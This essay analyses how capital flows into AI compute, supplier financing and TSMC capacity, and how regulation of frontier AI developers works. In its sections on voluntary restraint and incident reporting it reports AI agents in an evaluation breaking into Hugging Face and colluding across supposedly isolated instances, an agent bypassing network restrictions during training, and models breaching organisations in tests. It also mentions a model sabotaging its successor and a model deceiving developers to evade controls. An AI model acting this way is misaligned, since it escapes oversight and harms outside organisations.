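Until recently, big technology companies could easily pay for this out of their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, their businesses brought in $402 billion of cash and they invested $257 billion, according to a Turkish tally, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the same months of 2026, they brought in $498 billion and invested $497 billion. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $66 billion on buybacks in the earlier period and nothing in the later one. The argument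 that big technology companies have too much cash to need investors was fair in 2025, but it no longer fits most of them.

Bonds have supplied much of the outside money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same article cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds, its first sale in five years, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold $25 billion, according to Ma (2026) in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*.

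Lenders have begun to ask for more in return. To sell $25 billion of bonds in July, Amazon had to offer an extra 18 to 21 basis points of yield on the longest ones, Ma reports. Investors ordered 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March. The extra interest costs Amazon at most about $50 million a year, a tiny amount beside the $220 billion it plans to invest in 2026. The effect would be larger if Amazon now demanded a higher return from every new project. If its investment fell by 10 percent for each added percentage point, as the previous section assumed for Nvidia, an extra 20 basis points would cut its spending by $4.4 billion. No such cut is visible in Amazon's plan for the year, which by Fitzgerald's count rose from $200 billion in January to $220 billion in July and stayed there in October, although cheaper debt might have allowed a larger increase.

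Firms that build data centres can also borrow against the rent that a future tenant has promised to pay, so they can raise money on an AI developer's promise before the developer pays anything. Anthropic, for example, has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

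Investors had also expected the leading AI developers to list on the stock market. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that SpaceX did so in June and raised $85.7 billion. Anthropic followed on 19 November with an offering of $81.3 billion. Nearly all the shares were new, so about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to earlier shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

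OpenAI hasn't listed and now expects to do so in the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In the meantime, it has been trying to raise money privately. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and it now seeks no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors can therefore withhold billions of dollars in new capital from a leading developer, which no realistic sale of existing shares would achieve.

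It is less clear how much compute depends on any one of these deals. By The Tech Portal's figures, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing, and only $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due within 12 months. The November money therefore didn't pay for the next year's chips. It matters more for later years, because it gives suppliers and lenders who are deciding whether to build more reason to believe Anthropic will be able to pay.

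### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of Anthropic's new shareholders also sell it compute. Alongside the listing, seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists the amounts: $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from TSMC's investment arm. TSMC's board has also approved up to $500 million for OpenAI. Chipmakers may also help cloud companies raise money. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with the backing of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

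These deals have raised concerns about *circular financing*, as Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* notes. The money a supplier pays for a customer's shares can come back as payment for chips. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $3 billion to make. Nvidia has in effect swapped the chips for shares. If it couldn't have sold those chips otherwise, it got a $10 billion stake for $3 billion, and the world gained some working compute. But in a shortage Nvidia could have sold them to another buyer for cash, so the investment mainly affects which developer gets them.

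Headline totals also count some money twice. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round* quotes a filing that describes Google's purchase as part of an investment it had already promised. According to SmartAsset's history of Anthropic's funding, Google agreed in April to invest up to $40 billion in the company, with $30 billion of that dependent on performance targets, and the $65 billion private round Anthropic announced in May included $15 billion that cloud companies had committed earlier.

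Circular financing probably speeds up the build-out in good years but makes it more fragile in bad ones. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would lose sales while its stakes in customers lost value, leaving it less to invest in the next customer.

### How much of an extra dollar buys chips

When buyers spend more on chips, part of the money pays for additional chips and part of it raises the price of chips that somebody would have bought anyway. The split depends on the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which output grows when the price rises by one percent. If this elasticity is s, then for a small increase in spending

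share of the extra money that buys additional chips = s / (1 + s)

If the elasticity of chip supply is 0.25, 20 cents of each extra dollar buys additional chips and 80 cents goes into higher prices. If the elasticity is 4, those shares are reversed. Supply is usually inelastic over a few months, when producers can only run their existing plants harder, and much more elastic over the several years it takes to build new ones.

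The big cloud companies have faced inelastic supply. Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft had the money but couldn't spend it in time. The table shows how long it takes to add supply for shortages of this kind, along with the most recent evidence.

| Bottleneck | Time to add supply | Evidence on the shortage |
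|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | Two to three years for a new factory | In January 2026, TSMC expected to add significant capacity only in 2028 and 2029 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC adds capacity every year | In October 2026, TSMC still couldn't meet demand |
| High-bandwidth memory | New production lines, some of which customers have offered to pay for | Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 |
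| Power and data centres | TSMC's customers said they started on power five to six years ahead | Microsoft's suppliers delivered capacity late in 2026 |

The January statements come from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Wei had asked cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity for their planned data centres. They told him that they had prepared for this years ago, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He had also checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no problem. But customers who want more chips have an obvious reason to say that everything else is ready, and Microsoft's delays suggest that it wasn't ready everywhere.

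Wei's account also seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that wafers limited AI chips less than packaging or memory did. This may be partly because "silicon from TSMC" includes packaging. TSMC said in July that packaging was still in short supply, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In October it said that demand for packaging still exceeded supply despite large yearly expansions, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*. AI chip designers also have less to gain from outbidding phone makers than they did in the years Epoch AI studied. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, already brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones only 21 percent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

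Extra money that reaches a company at full capacity raises its profits first. TSMC kept 66.4 percent of its third-quarter revenue after production costs. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain heard the company assert its bargaining power more and more openly. High profits eventually lead to new supply, because the company can pay to expand and rivals want a share. Until then, a cloud company that raises an extra billion dollars for chips mostly takes them from another buyer or pays more for the chips it would have bought anyway.

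Money that builds a factory has the opposite timing. Wei said that the $52 billion to $56 billion TSMC then planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. For those two years the company would rely on getting more out of its existing plants. One way is to convert equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one, which NOWnews reports it is doing. (The names stand for generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.)

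Yet TSMC doesn't need outside money to build. It made a net profit of $23.6 billion in the third quarter and put $13.8 billion into factories and equipment, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Lending it another billion dollars would probably not lead it to build another billion dollars' worth of factories. TSMC holds back because the buyers may be gone by the time a new factory opens.

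### Whether TSMC holds back the whole industry

Stratechery calls this caution "the TSMC brake". TSMC's capital spending fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, while ChatGPT's success was prompting cloud companies to spend far more. Stratechery argues that this lower spending caused the later shortage, because factories take years to build, and that TSMC has been limiting the AI build-out ever since.

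The caution is rational for TSMC. Nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs come from plants and machines it has already paid for, so its costs hardly fall when orders do. Wei said he was "very nervous" about the 2026 budget and that a careless investment would be a disaster for the company. If TSMC builds too little, though, most of the loss falls on its customers, who can't sell computing time they don't have. Stratechery concludes that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC build faster. But a designer who moves a chip to another manufacturer needs years to get it working and may end up with a worse product.

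TSMC has since raised the amount it expects to spend in 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, a range it left unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The middle of that range is 51 percent above the $41 billion it spent in 2025, whereas the January plan implied a rise of 32 percent. Shanghai Metals Market reports that TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, instead of the usual four or five. Production should start at a new 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and at a second Arizona plant in the third quarter, and TSMC expects to more than double its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre chips in 2027, according to NOWnews.

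TSMC is therefore less of a brake on AI development than it was in January, but its investment is still growing more slowly than its customers'. The four cloud companies' investment grew by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. For 2027, analysts on average expect TSMC to spend $75 billion, about 21 percent more than in 2026, and the highest forecast that Shanghai Metals Market cites is $90 billion, or 45 percent more. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America thinks the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about 59 percent more than in 2026 if the figure covers the same four firms. TSMC may also miss its own spending target for 2026. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40 percent more than in the third, to reach the bottom of its target range.

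These growth rates are only a rough test, because the cloud companies' budgets also pay for land, power equipment and memory, and rising memory prices increase those budgets without adding compute. A bigger problem for Stratechery's argument is that TSMC wasn't the only bottleneck. If it had built more wafer factories in 2023, much of the extra output might have had to wait for memory. TSMC also seems to think that limited packaging capacity holds back its wafer sales. When asked in July about competition from other firms' packaging, it said their entry would help it sell more wafers. Stratechery's argument explains part of the present shortage well, but it doesn't show that faster expansion by TSMC alone would have produced many more AI chips.

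TSMC's planning suggests that prepayments and binding orders could speed up chip production. Before settling the 2026 budget, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, spent three to four months talking to customers and to their customers, a group that includes AI developers such as Anthropic, to find out whether the demand was real. A prepayment or binding order moves the risk of an empty factory from TSMC to the buyer, and a developer that has just raised $100 billion can make such an order credible. Conversely, if OpenAI's disappointing funding round made TSMC doubt that AI developers could pay in 2029, TSMC might build less now, and the round would reduce compute by far more than the missing $10 billion would have bought.

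### From extra chips to faster progress

More compute doesn't speed up research in direct proportion. With more of it, researchers can run more experiments at once, but they also need ideas, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The research elasticity summarises all of this in one number. If C is research compute and e is the elasticity, then

pace of progress = constant × C^e

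Suppose a shortage of capital leaves developers with 20 percent less research compute than they would otherwise have. At an elasticity of one half, progress would be about 11 percent slower (0.8^0.5 ≈ 0.894). It would be about 5 percent slower at an elasticity of one quarter, and 20 percent slower at an elasticity of one. Nobody has measured the elasticity well. Developers have added compute and researchers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Gan's figure of one half could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

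The delay also depends on how compute grows afterwards. If research compute stays constant, an 11 percent slower pace adds about six weeks to each year's worth of progress, so the delay keeps growing. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a developer with 20 percent less than planned is 1.9 months behind schedule in compute. As long as its compute keeps growing at that rate, it can never fall more than 1.9 months behind in capability either, whatever the elasticity. A one-time loss of funding therefore matters much less than a lasting fall in the growth rate.

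Developers also decide how much of their compute goes into research. Anthropic told investors that it can shift a single pool of chips between research, model development, customers and its own use of Claude, according to Republic World's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft Among Seven Firms Committing USD 26 Billion To Anthropic*. Compute that serves customers speeds up research only indirectly, through the revenue it earns or the help that AI models give researchers. Some research compute goes into safety. Anthropic (2026) said that its May funding round would advance safety and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) as well as expand compute for growing demand. Capital that a developer spends on safety research may be worth having for anyone who wants to reduce risk, even if it also brings forward the next model.

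### Training compute and better algorithms

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Capital spending alone can't explain this growth, since even the 84 percent rise in spending over the past year is less than a doubling. Developers must also have relied on better chips, longer training runs and a larger share of their compute for each run.

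Better algorithms have added to the effect of more compute. Another Epoch AI analysis from 2024, of language models released between 2012 and 2023, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14). Better algorithms therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8 each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Epoch AI concluded that growth in compute had still contributed more to performance than better algorithms.

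Capital also affects progress in algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, and some improvements only help in large models. A developer with less compute may therefore discover less as well as train smaller models. But it may also have a stronger reason to look for ways to use less compute, and it can copy methods that richer developers have published. These opposing effects are one more reason why the research elasticity is so uncertain.

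More training compute does not always produce a more capable model. Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5 earlier that year, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI had found better returns in post-training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of text and teaches a model to reason through problems. OpenAI could improve a smaller model this way faster than it could prepare another very large training run. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary because post-training would soon need a lot of compute too.

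The example is evidence against the idea that each advance needs a bigger training run, but it is weak evidence that compute as a whole doesn't matter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development. The final training runs of released models used only a minority of that research compute. The rest included experiments that help a developer decide what to train next. A shortage of capital would probably limit those experiments even in a year when the largest training run shrinks.

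### Following $1 billion down the chain

The effect of $1 billion of primary capital depends on which company receives it. As in the previous section, this example assumes that the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI compute and that the research elasticity is one half. An extra $1 billion of compute, divided between research and other uses in the usual proportions, then brings AI progress forward by 4.4 hours over a year. Most of the other inputs below are assumed round numbers.

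For example, an investor might buy $1 billion of new bonds from a cloud company. Amazon's July bond sale attracted orders for 2.5 times the amount on offer, so other lenders would probably have bought these bonds at a slightly higher yield. We therefore assume that the company invests only $100 million more than it would have without this investor. Chips are scarce, so at a supply elasticity of 0.25, only $20 million of this becomes additional compute. This speeds up AI development by about five minutes.

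Suppose a customer's prepayment persuades TSMC to build a $1 billion wafer factory that it wouldn't have built otherwise. The factory produces nothing for two to three years, then $400 million of wafers a year from 2029. Wafers are a small part of the cost of a data centre. At its third-quarter rate, TSMC earns about $127 billion a year from high-performance computing, and the world spends roughly $8 on AI compute for each dollar of this revenue. If wafers are the only bottleneck, buyers pay for the remaining parts themselves, and the factory makes $3.2 billion of extra compute possible each year. If the world spends $2 trillion a year on AI compute by then, AI development gains about seven hours for each year of production.

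Suppose an AI developer raises an extra $1 billion and spends $700 million of it on compute. Anthropic pays SpaceX alone $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so $1 billion would cover about 24 days of that contract. In the short run, the developer gets its compute by displacing other users. If it uses half of that compute for research, the displaced users would have used 30 percent for research, and the world spends $300 billion a year on research compute, then the world gains $140 million of research compute at current prices, and progress comes about two hours earlier.

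| Route | Time gained per year | Assumption that matters most | Result if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 5 minutes | Other lenders would have supplied 90 percent of the money | 53 minutes if nobody else would have lent |
| Factory | 7 hours, from 2029 | Wafers are the only bottleneck | Nothing if memory or power is scarcer |
| Funding round | 2 hours | The developer does more research with its compute than the users it displaces | Nothing if they would have done as much; 7 hours if it spends all of the compute on research |

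By the previous section's estimates, $1 billion spent on existing Nvidia shares brings AI progress forward by about half a minute. The bond has ten times that effect, and the other two routes have hundreds of times that effect. These estimates are rough, and a different research elasticity would change them all in proportion, but the ranking is fairly robust unless the assumptions in the last two columns fail. At the funding round's rate, the $105 billion that Anthropic raised in November from its listing and its suppliers would bring AI progress forward by about nine days. That is probably too high, since Google had already promised part of the money and Anthropic had plenty of cash. It could also be too low, because it leaves out any factory that a supplier decides to build once it trusts that Anthropic can pay.

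## What national regulation can require and enforce

Investors can change how much money AI developers have, but a government can also tell developers what to do with it. A law can make a developer publish its safety plans, admit auditors, set compute aside for safety research or stop training altogether. Such a law lowers risk only if officials can tell when a developer breaks it, the penalty matters to a company worth a trillion dollars or more, and the law makes developers do something they wouldn't have done anyway.

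### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Developers began publishing safety policies in September 2023, though no law required them to. The policies set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what protections it will add, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later. By 2025, twelve had published theirs.

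Many people understood Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a post on the EA Forum, describes this impression but notes that Anthropic had never clearly committed to proving safety to a high standard. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new policy meant Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition removes much of the pledge's value, because a pledge to pause would matter most in a close race.

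Developers did pause some training later that year, after security incidents involving their own systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, another agent got past network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic disclosed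 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses hurt the companies somewhat, so voluntary restraint can work. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart, and it stopped only after an incident. A company with less money or less public attention might have carried on.

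On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These measures are sensible, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

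### The laws on the books

Three laws place duties on developers of the largest models.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | All: document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data. Above the threshold: evaluate and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
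| California's SB 53 | Developers that train above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million of yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

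The EU's duties for general-purpose models are separate from its rules for high-risk uses of AI. In July, it postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The EU could fine a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue $1.5 billion, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, or 0.002 percent of revenue. Unless violations multiply, the Californian fine deters mainly through bad publicity.

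These laws have been enforced so little that, for now, they can only be judged by their design. The EU has had the power to fine developers for only four months, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. In September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but an investigation may not lead to a penalty.

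### The fight over state laws

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Much of the federal effort has gone into *preemption*, or overriding state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). That December, Trump signed an executive order that cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

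None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). They may still have had an effect. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same threshold as California's passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate.

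Congress has considered two main bills. A draft from June would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to adopt risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also bar states from adding their own duties in those areas.

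Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats can't pass the bill alone, because their 56 Senate seats are four short of the number needed to end debate, and Trump could veto it.

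A federal law that replaces stricter state laws could give the country one consistent standard but reduce safety. A federal minimum that states can exceed avoids this, but developers would still have to follow several sets of rules, which the industry wanted to escape.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Disclosure is the lightest of these requirements. The developer describes its tests and safeguards, and journalists, researchers, customers and officials check whether it keeps to them. California and New York rely mostly on disclosure. A developer can satisfy such a law with a vague plan, because the law generally requires it to follow its own plan and doesn't specify how safe its models must be.

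California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The law also covers harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so only the deception clause seems likely to apply, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that. The definition is too narrow, because it leaves unclear whether the most alarming AI incident of the year had to be reported.

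Broader definitions also cause problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still hasn't settled which incidents companies must report.

Even a perfect incident report can't prevent the incident it describes, but it can help regulators and other developers learn from a small failure before a large one happens. It therefore makes sense to require reports of near misses and to keep penalties low for those who report honestly.

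### Compute thresholds

Regulators need a way to decide which developers a law covers before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it in advance and has records to prove it. The US threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts nearly every university and start-up.

A fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of capability over time, though. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.8 a year, as Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023, then after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the US rules. Growing budgets would also push an increasing number of ordinary models above the threshold. Compute can misrank models even within one company and one year, since OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the weaker GPT-4.5.

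The threshold is therefore best for deciding whom to examine. A regulator can raise or lower it each year, and can add a second test based on measured capability so that dangerous models that were cheap to train are also examined.

### Outside audits

To check a developer's claims about a frontier model, an auditor needs access to internal models, training records and staff, and permission to report what it finds. Some of this already happens by agreement. Several companies share information with METR for its report on frontier risks, and METR has had employee-level access to systems at Anthropic, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

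California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state license private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence in court if its model injured someone or damaged property. This gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer the certifier with the weakest requirements. If certifiers compete for customers, standards could fall until the certificate protects developers more than the public. A regulator could prevent some of this by choosing each developer's certifier and paying certifiers from a levy on all developers.

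### Liability and licensing

Under *liability* rules, a developer pays for the harm it causes. The prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to find the right precautions, so nobody has to decide on them beforehand. This works well for harms that a court can measure and a company can afford to pay for.

Liability law works less well for catastrophes, because the damage can exceed what a company is able to pay. If releasing a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it will take too little care. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but no insurer could cover $50 trillion, and if everyone died there would be nobody to sue.

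Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxing developers in advance for the risk of their models falls short, because developers disagree about how dangerous their models are and the regulator can't see what each one believes. They recommend that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial and, if there is a trial, use the results to allow or withdraw the model.

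This is close to *licensing*, in which a developer may not train or release a model until an agency approves it. Licensing is the strongest of the ordinary instruments because delay hurts the developer, not the regulator, but it can fail if the agency can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to test models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's staff and tools.

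The EU comes closest to having a licensing power. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only after the model exists. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of US business leaders, wants the American government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Any rule tied to release can miss a model that the developer uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in an evaluation.

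### The economic case for gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to have very harmful uses. Each sector of their model economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. A disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful, and sectors already using it may then be unable to switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more confident people can reasonably be that none is coming.

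A sector should switch when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. It depends on the probability μ that a disaster will ever come, the yearly rate λ at which it would arrive, the probability η that the sector couldn't switch back, and the damage δ per unit of quality. The growth rates gₙ and gₒ and the discount rate ρ convert future output and damage into present value.

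For example, suppose the new technology is twice as good as the old one and improves by 3 percent a year, while the old one improves by 1 percent. Future output is discounted at 5 percent a year, and half the sectors couldn't switch back. There is a 10 percent chance that a disaster is coming at all, and if one is, it arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year. With α at 1, a sector should switch if the yearly damage after a disaster would be less than 2.75 times its output. After seven and a half years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to 5 percent. This change alone raises the limit from 2.75 to 4.75, so more sectors should switch.

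If the new technology improves by 4 percent a year instead of 3, the limit falls from 2.75 to about 1.9. This is because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while society can still get the benefits later if it waits. Acemoglu and Lensman find that unregulated firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, the government can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

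This supports careful use of AI much more strongly than slower development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same pace however few sectors use it. People also learn about the danger just by waiting, whereas in practice they may have to use AI to discover its problems. In another model, by Joshua Gans, society learns from adoption, and faster adoption is generally better. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people survive a disaster and can respond to it, and they note that their way of counting damages may not suit existential risks.

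### Required shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal, which its members wrote in about a week and call tentative, deals with development directly. They would start strict pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering, and their median estimates for when that will happen fall between 2027 and 2030. The simplest of their four options is a temporary pause. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow progress most when models are improving fastest. The third would set minimum shares of compute, and the fourth would set a maximum level of risk.

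Under the compute rule, a developer might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check this split. The company would also promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others, since either could let compute used to serve customers contribute to capability research.

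Safety research is harder to check because much of it also makes models more capable. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company could still do capability research with its safety compute, but it would pay the whole cost while its competitors got the benefits. But companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. For this reason, the proposal would start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it once the research seems useful.

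Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the delay. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety work would help capability research as much as an extra 5 percent of compute, so capability research would effectively have 10 percent instead of the 50 percent that Gan assumes at full speed. With his research elasticity of one half, this stretches his 18-month scenario to about 28 months. Without the help from safety work, it would take about 33 months. This five-month difference shows why it matters how well auditors can separate the two kinds of research.

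The compute for a safety minimum can come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two. Taking it from customers keeps new models on schedule but gives customers less service. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when development ends. In the paper's scenario, the compute should come from customers if more than 63.5 percent of all compute would serve them after development ends. Otherwise, capability research should give up compute too. This answer reverses if capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute at full speed. One developer's accounts show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from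 research.

Shifting resources from serving customers to safety research can still reduce the risk substantially. In Gan's scenario, if customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months and most of the safety work is done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Both results depend on his assumption about how productive safety research is.

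### Safety cases and a ceiling on risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. The burden of proof is on the developer, which knows the most about its model. The developer has to explain why the model is safe, and reviewers look for gaps in the explanation.

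The AI Futures Project's preferred long-run rule would add a *risk ceiling*. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the probability that a company causes an existential catastrophe over the coming period. The government would average their estimates and could forbid a company from exceeding an average of, for example, 1 percent a month. Unlike a pause or a compute share, this would reward anything that makes AI safer. A company that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor could withdraw the saboteur, and a company that switched to slower but more understandable methods would earn permission to move faster elsewhere.

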